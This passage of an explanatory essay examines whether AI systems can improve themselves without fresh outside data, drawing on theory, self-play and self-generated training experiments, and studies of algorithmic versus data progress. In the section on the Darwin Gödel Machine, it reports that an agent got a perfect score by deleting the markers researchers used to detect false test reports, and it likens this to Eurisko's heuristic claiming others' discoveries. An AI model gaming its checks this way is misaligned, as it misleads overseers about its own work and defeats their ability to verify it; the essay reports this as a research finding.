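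Zenil also considers an α that shrinks gradually. Each round of training adds a small random error, and fresh data help correct the model. As this correction weakens, the errors accumulate and the model's average output drifts like a random walk. Using several models slows the deterioration but doesn't stop it if they all learn from their pooled output.

Zenil concludes that fresh data are always necessary. From his equation for the drift, we can estimate how much might be enough. If the errors are independent with typical size σ, and a fixed share α of the data is fresh, the drift levels off at σ/√(2α − α²). That is about 2.3σ when a tenth of the data is fresh, and about 7σ when a hundredth is. So a small share of real data could hold a model roughly in place, at least in this simple setting. Experiments are needed to tell whether real models degrade this way.

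The result depends on two assumptions that can be challenged. The first is that the model imitates all of its predecessor's output, both good and bad. Even perfect imitation would only reproduce the same model, so nothing in the process favours improvement. A filter that discards wrong answers would. Zenil accepts this for "a formal, executable environment" such as a chess engine or a compiler, but says that no perfect verifier exists for language or the physical world. He argues that learned or crude verifiers will also fail, but his proofs cover imitation and don't establish how good an imperfect verifier must be for the model to improve.

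He also equates recursive self-improvement with α going to zero, which he calls the autonomy requirement. But Good's argument requires only a machine that can design its successor without people, and such a machine could still get new data by reading the news, running experiments or inspecting a warehouse.

### Counting outside help

*The Computational Boundary of Inference* (Lu, 2026) accounts more strictly for what comes from outside. It starts with a resource A, such as a database that the AI may consult. The "layer" C(A) is the set of all yes-or-no tasks that some program could answer correctly, on every input, with access to A and unlimited time. However often the AI rewrites its solver, evaluator and improver, one fixed program with access to A could simulate the whole process, edits included, so any task that the process as a whole can decide was in C(A) from the start.

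The resource-accounting theorem extends this to an outside source E, such as a teacher or a laboratory. For every task the complete process can decide, some program could decide it by consulting both A and E. If a program could already compute E's answers from A, E adds no new tasks to the layer.

This limit rules out almost none of the gains people care about. A system's layer doesn't depend on its running time, so a fast algorithm and a brute-force search that takes billions of years count as equal. A payroll program and an AI that outperforms every human mathematician could both belong to the lowest layer. Lu says that staying inside one layer puts "no quantitative upper bound on practical improvement".

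A smaller result in the same paper is more useful for judging the relocation critique. If two situations are identical in everything the AI can observe but call for different answers, no rule can get both right, however much computation it uses. For example, two wholesalers might have the same records, but one has an empty shelf where its valves should be. The AI can't tell them apart by thinking longer, but it can after receiving one truthful message, and it can store the answer and never ask again.

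### What a finite computer can extract

The main reply to all these theorems is that their measures of information assume unlimited computing time. These measures leave out computational depth, which is the amount of computation needed to work out what known information implies, such as perfect play from the rules of chess.

Finzi and colleagues turned this reply into a measurement. Their "epiplexity", short for epistemic complexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can extract from data. To define it, they consider every program P that can predict the data X within a time limit T, and choose the one that minimises

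|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The first term, epiplexity, is the length of the program. The second, time-bounded entropy, is the average number of bits needed to record whatever the program fails to predict. Pure noise has a very short best program and a large unpredictable remainder. An endless 010101 has little of either. The best program for English text is long because the text contains a lot to learn.

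On this definition, computation can create information. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from noise, assuming such generators exist, as cryptographers believe. The string contains no more information than the seed for an observer with unlimited time, but for one with limited time it contains almost as many unpredictable bits as its length.

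Unpredictable bits are no use to a learner, so Finzi and colleagues also looked for structure. They used cellular automata, which are rows of cells that all update at once, each following a simple rule based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. They ran rows of 64 cells for 48 steps and trained language models to predict the last row from the first. With rule 15, the models soon predicted perfectly and had learned little. With rule 30, they made no progress. With rule 54, they kept improving as computation increased and absorbed a good deal of structure. The three rules are about equally short, so the differences came from what the computation had produced.

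The results for Rule 54 also suggested that such structure can substitute for computation. A model without enough computation to apply the rule step by step had to learn larger patterns instead, such as shapes that travel along the row and collide. Above a certain amount of computation, a model that could work through the steps did better, and the measured epiplexity dropped sharply.

In another experiment the researchers rearranged real data without adding any. They trained one model on chess games written as moves followed by the final board, and another on the same games with the board first. The board-first order was harder to predict, and the model learned more structure from it. After further training on new tasks, the board-first model was clearly better at judging who was ahead in a position, though about equal at chess puzzles.

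This answers the claim that processing can't create anything worth learning, but it doesn't show that existing data are enough for any particular task. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model has extracted, and that structure may be irrelevant to the task. Finzi and colleagues also calculate, from standard scaling laws, that the structure in a fixed dataset approaches a ceiling as computation grows, and that the ceiling rises with the size of the dataset. On this point their theory supports the data-bound view. Their estimates are also rough. Their two ways of measuring epiplexity often give values that differ several-fold, though they tend to rank datasets in the same order.

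According to *Financial Epiplexity* (2026), a simulator of market crises can teach a risk model a lot, because the model sees only the simulated prices and has to discover the patterns behind them. The gain can disappear if the model also gets the simulator's code. Either way, the model doesn't learn anything about real crises that the simulator's designers left out. Lenat reached the same conclusion about Eurisko's battles.

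### A number to factor and a code to guess

Two extreme cases show the difference. In the first, an AI has to find the two prime factors of a 2,048-bit number. The number determines its factors, so the AI lacks no information. It could try every possible divisor, but there are around 10³⁰⁸ of them. Under the standard security rating for numbers of this size, an attack takes about 2¹¹² steps, or some 160 million years on a machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second. Nobody has proved that factoring must be this hard. If a self-improving AI discovered a much faster method, it could go from failure to success without learning any new facts about the world, and it could confirm the answer with a single multiplication.

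In the other case, somebody has chosen a 40-bit code at random, and the AI may ask yes-or-no questions about it. There are 2⁴⁰ possible codes, or about 1.1 trillion. An AI that can only think to ask "Is it this one?" will need about 550 billion questions on average. A cleverer AI asks whether the first bit is 1, then the second, and so on, and finishes in 40 questions. No strategy has a lower average, because each answer carries at most one bit and the code contains 40. Lu proves that, in the worst case, learners that revise themselves between questions need r answers to tell 2ʳ possibilities apart.

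Self-improvement greatly reduces the number of questions the AI needs to ask to find the code, but only down to 40. Whether 40 is a serious limit depends on how long each answer takes. At one answer a second, the AI finishes in under a minute, but if each answer has to wait for the wholesaler's month-end, it needs more than three years.

The 40-bit minimum also assumes that the code is random. If a person based it on a birthday, an AI that knew about people might narrow it down to a thousand candidates and need only about ten answers. If a badly designed program generated the code from the time of day, the AI might be able to compute it outright.

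### Which case do practical tasks resemble?

Most tasks are a mixture, but it is often clear which part is harder.

| Task | What settles the answer | What the AI lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Prove or refute a conjecture | The axioms | Computation |
| Make a program faster without changing its output | The program and the chip | Computation, and a computer to time it on |
| Predict how a new drug binds to a known protein | Physics, in principle | Computation, though an experiment may be cheaper |
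| Diagnose a patient | The patient's body | Test results; better reasoning means fewer tests |
| Forecast sales of a new product | Choices that customers haven't made yet | Mostly observation |
| Learn a firm's unwritten rules | The habits of its staff | Observation, or somebody to ask |

The drug example shows why people can agree about the theorems but disagree about a task. Physics and the structures of the two molecules determine how they bind, so the task resembles factoring. But an exact simulation could require so much computation that a laboratory measurement is the only practical way to learn the answer. A better algorithm could make the simulation practical, and the task would then need much less data.

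For tasks that resemble the code, it helps to estimate how many bits are missing. Suppose the wholesaler has 10,000 lines of stock and the records are wrong for 2% of them, scattered at random. Finding out which lines are wrong takes at least 1,400 yes-or-no answers on average, compared with 10,000 if somebody checks every line. An AI that chose its questions perfectly could save most of the work, but somebody would still spend days in the warehouse. Much less information is needed to find out why the rebates are late. If an experienced accountant could think of eight equally likely explanations, three yes-or-no answers would identify the right one.

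*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, gives some support for this way of sorting tasks. It ranks the signals that AIs learn from, with formal verifiers at the top and a model's unaided assessment of its own work at the bottom. It finds that AIs have improved themselves most where the signal is strongest, as in mathematics and code. A formal verifier can settle a question only if the answer follows from information it already has, so these are largely the tasks that resemble factoring. The survey draws this pattern from many dissimilar studies, most of them only months old, rather than from a controlled comparison.

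### Schaul's conditions for learning in a closed system

*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024), by Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind, describes an agent learning inside a sealed system, with no inputs or outputs. An observer outside judges the agent's performance but can't send that judgement into the system. Schaul argues that the agent can master any capability the observer wants if three conditions are met. The feedback inside the system must be informative and agree with the observer's judgement. The agent's experience must cover everything the observer cares about. The agent must also have enough capacity (memory and computation), though Schaul expects any shortage to be temporary if computing power keeps growing.

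Schaul's example is an agent that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the prime numbers. The sealed system contains a proof checker and a collection of theorems and conjectures, and the agent earns a point for each one it proves for the first time. It can also state and store its own lemmas. Over time it learns to break hard theorems into reusable pieces, until its proved results include the hypothesis. Schaul presents this system as hypothetical, though not implausible.

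Factoring meets the feedback condition because the agent can check any answer by multiplying. The agent lacks the capacity to find the factors, or a method that needs less capacity. The secret code doesn't meet the feedback condition. Nothing inside the sealed system depends on the code, so the agent can't use any score computed there to tell the right guess from a trillion wrong ones.

Good feedback isn't enough either. Schaul makes coverage a separate condition because an agent may never come across a better behaviour, even if it would recognise one. An agent that learns from its own output also has to keep that output varied, or the output will drift into a narrow range, much as it does in Zenil's models.

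Schaul thinks no current method of training language models gives good enough feedback for a closed system. Predicting text grounds a model in real data, but it is a poor match for what users want and can't take the model beyond those data. Human ratings match what users want much better, but they come from people outside the system. A model trained to imitate the ratings could go inside the system, but the agent might learn to exploit that model's mistakes. Reinforcement learning uses feedback to correct an agent's behaviour and has no way to fix errors in the feedback itself.

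Schaul proposes many narrow "language games" instead, such as debates and negotiations, each with its own reliable score. Another critic would choose which games are worth playing. This critic can be less precise because it judges whole games by their results rather than every sentence the agent produces, but its judgments still have to match the observer's.

The system's builders must therefore put their knowledge into the critic before the system stops receiving new data. For the wholesaler's accounts, they could include the accounting standards and ten thousand past audit decisions, and the agent could practise against those for years. If auditors then changed their view of how to treat supplier rebates, the agent would keep getting better at satisfying their old view.

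## How far can AI systems get by training on their own output?

A model improves by training on its own output only if something separates the better output from the worse, and the experiments differ mainly in what they use to do this. In a board game, the rules do it without error. Other experiments use a test suite, a second model or a vote among the model's own answers, and the least successful ones use nothing.

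### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, learned chess from random play, without any human games. For a given position, its neural network assigns a probability to each legal move and predicts the result on a scale from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Before every move, the program searches about 800 continuations, mostly of moves that the network rates highly or that have scored well so far in the search. The moves it explores most tend to be better than the network's first choice.

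The program plays both sides this way until the game ends, and the rules give the true result, z. Training then adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where π is the share of the search that each move received, and the sum runs over the legal moves. Reducing (z − v)² makes the forecasts more accurate. Reducing the rest trains the network to guess at once what the search had to work out. The next search starts from better guesses, so it finds better moves, and these become the next training examples. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips, and overtook the strongest conventional program after four.

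Programmers had to write in the rules of chess, but those rules completely define what counts as winning. The search could also use them as a simulator, to compute exactly which position would follow any move.

### Problems and tests that people wrote

Reinforcement learning with a verifier gives language models a looser version of this loop. A program compares the final answer of each attempt with one that people supplied, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba with about 7 billion weights, averaged 39.8% on tests of programming and mathematics, and 48.6% after another group had trained it on 57,000 human-made maths problems.

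An attempt can pass this check and earn the reward even if it reached the right answer by wrong reasoning. A chess program can also win by luck, but the luck averages out over millions of games. With only a few thousand problems, a model can learn faulty reasoning.

The same kind of check can guide an AI that edits its own program instead of its weights. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, would rewrite itself only after proving that the change would help. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 replaces the proof with a test. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the system keeps an open-ended archive of modified agents, each a language model plus the code that gives it tools and instructions, and tests them on coding benchmarks. The system picks an agent from the archive to study a record of its own failures and edit its own code. If the edited agent still works, it joins the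 archive.

Jenny Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, ran it for 80 rounds. Its score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real bugs from public software projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on another coding test. The bugs and the tests came from programmers. Among other things, the agents had added better tools for viewing and editing files, and a step that tried several solutions and chose among them. The language model stayed the same throughout, so the gains came from better use of knowledge it already had.

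The researchers asked for an agent that would stop falsely reporting that it had run its tests. One agent got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the researchers used to detect false reports. This resembles Eurisko's heuristic H59, which added its own name to other heuristics' discoveries.

Agents are less successful at writing down know-how for later use. Chen and colleagues report that on the SkillsBench benchmark, human-written instructions raised agents' success rate by 16.2 points, while those written by language models made no measurable difference. Several projects in 2026 tried to close this gap, mostly by testing and revising the model-written instructions.

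A-Evolve-Training, another system in their survey, ran the whole post-training of a 30-billion-weight model for several weeks without human involvement. It proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, evaluated the results and chose which changes to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, where the best human entry scored 0.87, and placed 8th of roughly 4,000. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new records while the external score did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as evidence against a candidate. This self-correction is more impressive than anything Eurisko did, but it depended on an external score that could show the internal one was wrong.

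### Mathematics by search and proof checking

In mathematics, AI systems have gone well beyond what people had managed. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had posed in 1991. A wave can focus to a very sharp peak, but according to the conjecture it can't stay that way for long, so the focusing is much milder at a typical moment than at the worst one. The proof holds in every dimension and also settles two other well-known problems that follow from the conjecture, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. By the next day, OpenAI had a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step.

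The problem, the earlier cases and the general tools came from mathematicians' published work. Guth, Wang and Zhang had proved the conjecture in two dimensions in 2019, and Wang and Zahl had proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. Yang Liang (2026) writes in *OpenAI Announces Three Major Scientific Breakthroughs* that the key to the new proof was an auxiliary partial differential equation that nobody had used before. The model found this equation in its search, and Lean confirmed that the argument worked.

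It is hard to divide the credit more finely, because OpenAI has published little about how its models find proofs. On 6 October it released results on 372 open problems, but only ten came with the prompts and a summary of the model's attempts, as Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math*. Henry Yuen's expert reading of one proof helps. In 2016 he proved a theorem that limits how often players who share entangled particles can win many copies of a game at once. He couldn't show that their chances fall exponentially, but OpenAI's model did. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen writes that the model's proof starts where his 2016 paper left off, then gets past the limits of that approach with techniques that specialists in other fields probably knew "in some collective fashion".

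On this account, most of the ingredients already existed, but no one had combined them. Yuen had also tried the problem about a month before on an earlier model, GPT-5.5, which made little progress. The relevant literature can't have changed much in a month. The newer model may have had better training data, but a better ability to use the same mathematics seems a more likely explanation.

People may sometimes have helped more directly. Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working with Levent Alpöge on a related problem, alleged that OpenAI took up Navier–Stokes after learning which method the two were using. OpenAI denies this. If the allegation were true, the Navier–Stokes proof would be just as correct, but people would deserve more of the credit for knowing where to look.

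In the October release, OpenAI published results on 372 of the about 4,000 problems it had posed, or roughly 9%. By its own count, it had fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimated the average computing cost of a result at between $100 and $1,000. A 9% success rate is excellent here because a failed attempt wastes only computation and a checker can pick out the successes. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof. By 10 October, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which suggests that a model's output contains errors when it isn't strictly checked.

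In late October, OpenAI's system proved, with a Lean check, that the exponential time hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is that the time needed to solve a standard kind of logic puzzle always grows exponentially with the puzzle's size. Researchers had widely believed it and had assumed it in hundreds of papers. The result bears directly on whether human text limits how far AI systems can get, because a model that only imitated its training text would have kept reproducing that assumption.

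The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) objects in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* that all this may not generalise. OpenAI disclosed neither the procedure nor the training data, he notes, and the system might just be a clever use of Lean and synthetic data in a field where answers can be checked. There is some evidence against this. In May a general-purpose OpenAI model, not trained specially for mathematics, disproved a 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (OpenAI, 2026). But a general-purpose model may still have practised a great deal on checkable problems, so it remains unclear whether the method would work in other fields.

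### Tasks that the model writes for itself

In all these cases, people chose the problems. In *Absolute Zero*, a single language model both proposes the problems and solves them. As proposer, it writes a short program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs the program to get the output. As solver, it has to supply the missing part, which can be the output, an input that would lead to a given output, or a program that fits several examples, and Python checks the answer.

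The proposer's reward is 1 minus the solver's success rate, or zero if the solver always succeeds or always fails, so it learns to write tasks that are hard but possible. The researchers started with a single program that returns its input unchanged. The coding version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 40.2% to 50.4% on the same tests as before, 1.8 points above the best model of its size trained on human-made problems. Its average in mathematics rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although this training used only coding tasks.

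But the "zero" leaves out pretraining, when the base model learned from an enormous amount of human-written code and mathematics. The gains also depended heavily on the base model. The largest Qwen coding model in the study, with 14 billion weights, gained 13.2 points, and the smallest, with 3 billion, gained 5.7. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which started from only 16%, gained 3.2. Programs that shuffle lists and strings don't contain much mathematics, so the self-made tasks probably helped the model use mathematics it had already seen in pretraining.

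Rulin Shao and colleagues (2025) found more direct evidence for this in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained a Qwen model specialised in mathematics with random rewards. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 points, compared with 29 points when the rewards were correct. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the 21 points must have come from ability the model already had. Other families of models usually gained nothing from random rewards. Part of what looks like self-improvement in small models therefore comes from bringing out abilities learned in pretraining, which takes little compute.

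Later systems apply the same method to other subjects and use different amounts of outside information. *Dr. Zero* (2026) trains a model to answer questions with a search engine. Nobody writes the questions, but the search engine gives the model access to a large amount of human knowledge. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the proposer a few human-written examples to keep its tasks sensible. In *MM-Zero* (2026), a model that handles images improved from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in three rounds, and was still getting better after five.

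### When the model is also the judge

R-Zero removes the outside check as well. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes maths questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver tries each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. If p is the share of attempts that agree with this answer, the Challenger earns

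1 − 2|p − ½|

which is highest when the Solver agrees with itself half the time. The Solver then trains on the questions where between three and seven of the ten attempts agree.

Models can improve for a while by training on their own questions. A Qwen model with 4 billion weights gained about 7 points on seven maths tests in three rounds, and two models derived from Llama gained between 2 and 3. The Qwen model averaged 49.9% after training on its own questions and 50.6% when trained on human-labelled problems instead. Since the human labels added so little, the training probably brought out existing ability here too.

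Performance then fell, after the first round for the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion weights, and after the third for the 4-billion-weight model. The labels from the Solver's vote became less reliable as the questions got harder. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o check a sample of them, and the share it marked correct dropped from 79% to 63% over three rounds. When a single model played both roles, its labels were worse from the start and its performance peaked after one round.

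Wrong labels don't fully explain the decline. By a stricter count, the small model began to fail when about 71% of its labels were right, while the larger one kept improving until fewer than half were. Huang and colleagues suspect that the models also lose variety. *R-Diverse* supports this with its finding that R-Zero's questions differ on the surface but need nearly the same reasoning, and that old patterns come back in later rounds. Training the Challenger may not matter much. In *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization*, Deng, Wang and Wang (2026) left the question writer untrained, selected and altered its questions to suit the Solver, and got results competitive with R-Zero in less than half the time.

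*J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a better judge prolongs the gains. It adds a separate judge model that scores answers, and trains it along with the Challenger and the Solver. Training the judge on its own scores would reinforce its mistakes, so *J-Zero* uses pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it. The Solver's answer should be better than the Challenger's, because only the Solver is trained to answer questions. An answer assembled from solved sub-problems should be better than one the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

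The second assumption was wrong at first. An outside model preferred the assembled answer only 21% of the time in the first round, but more than half the time from the fourth round, and later 70–80% of the time. By then the Solver was good enough at the sub-problems for the extra work to improve the answer. J-Zero's small Qwen model improved through all ten rounds, from 44.9% to 54.4% on tasks with checkable answers and from 9.6% to 20.8% on open-ended ones such as creative writing. In the same experiments, R-Zero peaked at round two. A version of J-Zero with a frozen judge did about as well as the full version for three rounds and then levelled off.

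That comparison changes only the judge's training, so it is fairly strong evidence that the judge was the limiting factor. But other language models scored the open-ended tests, so part of that gain could come from a closer match to those models' scoring preferences. Chu and colleagues also built the judge from an existing reward model, which had already been trained on a large collection of preferences that people and AIs had compiled.

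When a model reviews its own answers without outside help, it can make them worse. In an early study by Jie Huang and colleagues (2023), which Chen and colleagues call an influential negative result, GPT-4 answered 95.5% of a set of school maths problems correctly. After it was asked to review and correct its answers, with no hint about which were wrong, its score fell to 91.5%, and a second review lowered it to 89%. GPT-4 is now an old model, and later work has trained models to revise well by rewarding correct revisions, but the reward again depends on a known answer. A more recent experiment, the Mirror Loop, put models from three companies through ten rounds of self-critique. The changes shrank with each round, by 55% overall, and were mostly rewording. A single step of outside verification in the third round made the changes larger again.

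Training a model on its own judgements can make it worse, because a model that rewards its own confident answers reinforces its confident mistakes most strongly. Chen and colleagues describe image models that learned to agree with themselves while using the picture less, and that could have reached perfect agreement without using it at all.

### Training with no selection at all

The decline in Zenil's proofs, where each model imitates its predecessor's unfiltered output, is usually called model collapse. In the best-known demonstration, published in *Nature* in 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each successor on text written by the model before it. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, the model continued a passage about medieval architecture with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

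The decline depends on throwing the old data away. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original text in every generation, the models got only slightly worse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, 2024) tested both replacing the data in each generation and adding to them, using text, molecules and images. Errors grew when the old data were replaced but stayed under control when they were kept.

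A simple case shows why. Suppose each model has to learn a single average, and each new batch of samples adds a random error with variance s². If every batch replaces the last, the errors pile up, and after n generations the variance is ns². If the batches accumulate, the newest is only 1/n of the data, so its error moves the average only 1/n as far. The total variance is then

s²(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

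which never reaches 1.65s². After a hundred generations, the typical error is ten times the original under replacement and less than 1.3 times the original under accumulation.

By that point only 1% of the accumulated data is real, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Zenil's earlier argument required a fixed minimum share of fresh data. In *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) call that condition too strong, because a shrinking share can still add up to unlimited correction. Old data can stop the decline, but growth needs an outside criterion, such as a proof checker or an experiment. According to Chen and colleagues, nobody has established how little outside signal is enough.

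### Do gains track the strength of the verifier?

In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank formal verifiers as the top signal, followed by the results of running code, trained judges, and finally a model's own confidence or agreement with itself. They describe the link between this ranking and the strength of self-improvement as a pattern in the literature, "not a measured law".

The most extreme results fit the pattern that systems improve further with stronger verifiers. AlphaZero and the October proofs went beyond the best humans, while unaided self-critique produced no improvement. But computation could explain some of this pattern, since OpenAI and DeepMind used far more of it than the zero-data experiments, which trained small models for tens or hundreds of steps. The subject could also explain some of it, because strong verifiers exist mainly in subjects such as mathematics and programming,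 where pretraining text is unusually good.

Closer comparisons give a more mixed result. Huang and colleagues tested R-Zero, which learns from a model's own majority vote, against Absolute Zero, which learns from running code, on the same four base models. R-Zero scored higher in mathematics with all four models and in general reasoning with three, even though running code should be the more reliable signal. The gap may partly reflect the training material, since R-Zero practised on maths questions and Absolute Zero on code. *Spurious Rewards* isolates the signal better, and there training on the model's own majority vote raised scores by 27 points, nearly as much as the 29 points from training on correct answers.

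A strong verifier doesn't guarantee steady progress either. Chen and colleagues cite a study of code training in which every reward was correct, but the success rate rose and then collapsed within the same run, sometimes almost to zero, because the training process was unstable.

The ranking better predicts how long the gains last. R-Zero stopped improving after three rounds at most, J-Zero's frozen judge helped for a few rounds, and its trained judge was still helping in the tenth. A proof checker never accepts a false proof, however many rounds a system runs. The evidence fits a narrower claim than the survey's, which is that the verifier doesn't matter much while training brings out what a model already knows but matters a great deal once the model has to go beyond that knowledge.

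### Is a verifier relocated knowledge?

Every verifier contains knowledge that somebody put there, so the relocation critique applies to all of them. But verifiers differ in how much more knowledge they need for each new task.

| Verifier | Where its knowledge comes from | What a new task requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of a game | The game's inventors | Nothing, until the game changes |
| Proof checker | Logic, and the programmers who built it | A formal statement of the problem |
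| Software tests | Programmers who know what the software should do | New tests for each program |
| Trained judge | Many past judgements by people or AIs | More judgements, if the answers are of a new kind |
| The model's own vote | Pretraining text | Nothing, but it is often wrong on hard problems |
| An experiment or an audit | The world | Another observation, and the wait for it |

People built Lean once, and it can check proofs in every branch of mathematics, including proofs that no human could have found. Lean is relocated human knowledge, but that hardly limits what a system can achieve with it. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, which is usually far easier than finding the proof. The critique that human knowledge has only been relocated is stronger for software tests, because programmers have to write new ones for each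 program, and strongest for skills that can only be tested in the outside world.

J-Zero's judge is harder to classify. It started from human preferences but improved by comparing quick answers with answers that had taken more work, so part of its later skill came from computation. A system that could keep improving this way would need less and less outside judgement. Ten rounds with a small model are too few to tell whether J-Zero could do so, or whether its judge would eventually drift away from what people want with nobody to correct it.

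## Has AI progress come from better learning algorithms or from better data?

If most of AI's past gains came from better learning algorithms, an AI that designs such algorithms could perhaps sustain those gains by itself. If they came from better data, further gains may depend on a supply of data that such an AI can't design. The historical record doesn't clearly show which mattered more, because the usual measure of progress lumps algorithms and data together.

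Training GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, originally cost about $43,000. By January 2026, the programmer Andrej Karpathy could beat its test score for about $73, according to figures quoted by the blogger Simon Willison (2026). Cheaper chips account for part of this 600-fold drop. To exclude chip prices, researchers count the arithmetic operations in a training run instead of the dollars, and track how the number needed to reach a chosen test score falls from year to year. They usually call this fall "algorithmic progress".

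Suppose a developer in 2023 needed 100 units of computation to bring a model to 60% on some exam, and another developer in 2025 needs only 25. The newer model has a better learning algorithm, but it also learned from cleaner text. A researcher who sees only these two runs can say that efficiency rose fourfold, but not why. Finding out takes two more runs, each of which mixes old and new:

| | 2023 text | 2025 text |
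|---|---|---|
| 2023 algorithm | 100 | 50 |
| 2025 algorithm | 50 | 25 |

Here the new algorithm and the new text each halve the number of units needed, so each accounts for a twofold share of the fourfold gain. If each of the extra runs had instead needed 80 units, most of the gain would have come from combining the new algorithm with the new text, and there would be no fair way to divide it between them.

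A study that only counts operations attributes the gains from a larger training set to computation and the gains from a better one to algorithms. The computation in a training run is roughly six times the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training the same model on twice as much text takes twice the computation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists data as a separate driver and reports that training sets have grown about 2.5-fold a year.

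In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress", which covers both algorithms and data. Ho's best guess is that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50. The range is wide because companies often keep secret how much computation they use for training, and few benchmarks stay useful for long.

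Computation has probably mattered more at the frontier. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compares 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a broad exam, and attributes 80–90% of the best models' performance to computation. Computation at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold, while progress shared across the field was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in computation. If developers had split the 5,000-fold increase evenly between larger models and more text, the text would have grown about 70-fold.

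Below the frontier, developers differ widely in how much they get from their computation. By the same estimates, Microsoft gets about 60 times as much as small developers do, and DeepSeek gets 2.3 times as much. Mertens and colleagues list good datasets, fine-tuning methods and engineering skill among the possible reasons, but their method can't separate the effects of these.

### Swapping the algorithm and the data

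Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that better data accounts for most of the progress. The main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the contents of the benchmarks. In Millidge's view, this prepared Qwen3 specifically for the tests, whereas Llama 2 probably contains more knowledge of things they don't cover, such as obscure forum posts from 2008.

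Millidge bases this judgement on experience, not detailed measurements, and proposes filling in a table like the one above with real models. Ho finds the argument plausible. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so if efficiency grew tenfold a year, the newer model should be about a million times as efficient, and the two designs don't look different enough to explain so large a gain.

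Ho thinks the strongest evidence that progress has come from better data is synthetic data and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. But the 3% leaves out the computation used to train the teacher, so part of this gain comes from earlier computation. Some studies that try to exclude distilled models still find very fast progress, and Ho isn't sure that data quality can explain all of it.

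In September 2026, Dwarkesh Podcast published *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a small version of Millidge's experiment by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han. They chose a public training recipe and a public text collection to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained models with the different combinations of recipe and text. The oldest collection holds web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The newest starts from a scrape of the whole internet and filters it with a classifier that predicts which pages will improve a model. Patel and Han scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice.

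At Patel and Han's largest budget, newer text cut the computation needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes cut it 3.7-fold. In multiplicative terms, data accounts for about two thirds of the improvement, but this figure is rough because the gains seem to overlap. Independent gains would multiply to about 44-fold, while the combined gain Patel and Han report, 1.57-fold a year, comes to only about 15-fold over six years. With an overlap that large, the shares depend on which change is counted first.

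Most of the collections are different selections from the same crawl of the web. Better extraction and filtering produced the gain, with few new observations of the world. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out to Patel and Han that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by testing one selection after another. Much "data progress" therefore fits the algorithm-led view too, not just the data-bound view, because it gets more out of information that people have already recorded. It can't continue forever, because selecting from a fixed stock of data can only improve results so much.

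The result may also not hold for large models. These runs used less than a millionth of the computation used to train today's leading models, and poor text harms small models more because they have so little capacity. Which text is better also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and patents, scored much lower here than models trained on the Reddit-based collection, probably because high scores depend on knowledge of ordinary web prose.

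The comparison may also undervalue the newer recipes, since many design changes were meant to make large training runs possible, not to make small ones more efficient. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a reply to Ho by the researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a 2019 change that made long documents practical by saving memory, although models with this change did worse than models without it on documents of the same length. In a study of efficiency at a fixed length, the change would look like a step backwards.

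### Which inventions account for the gains

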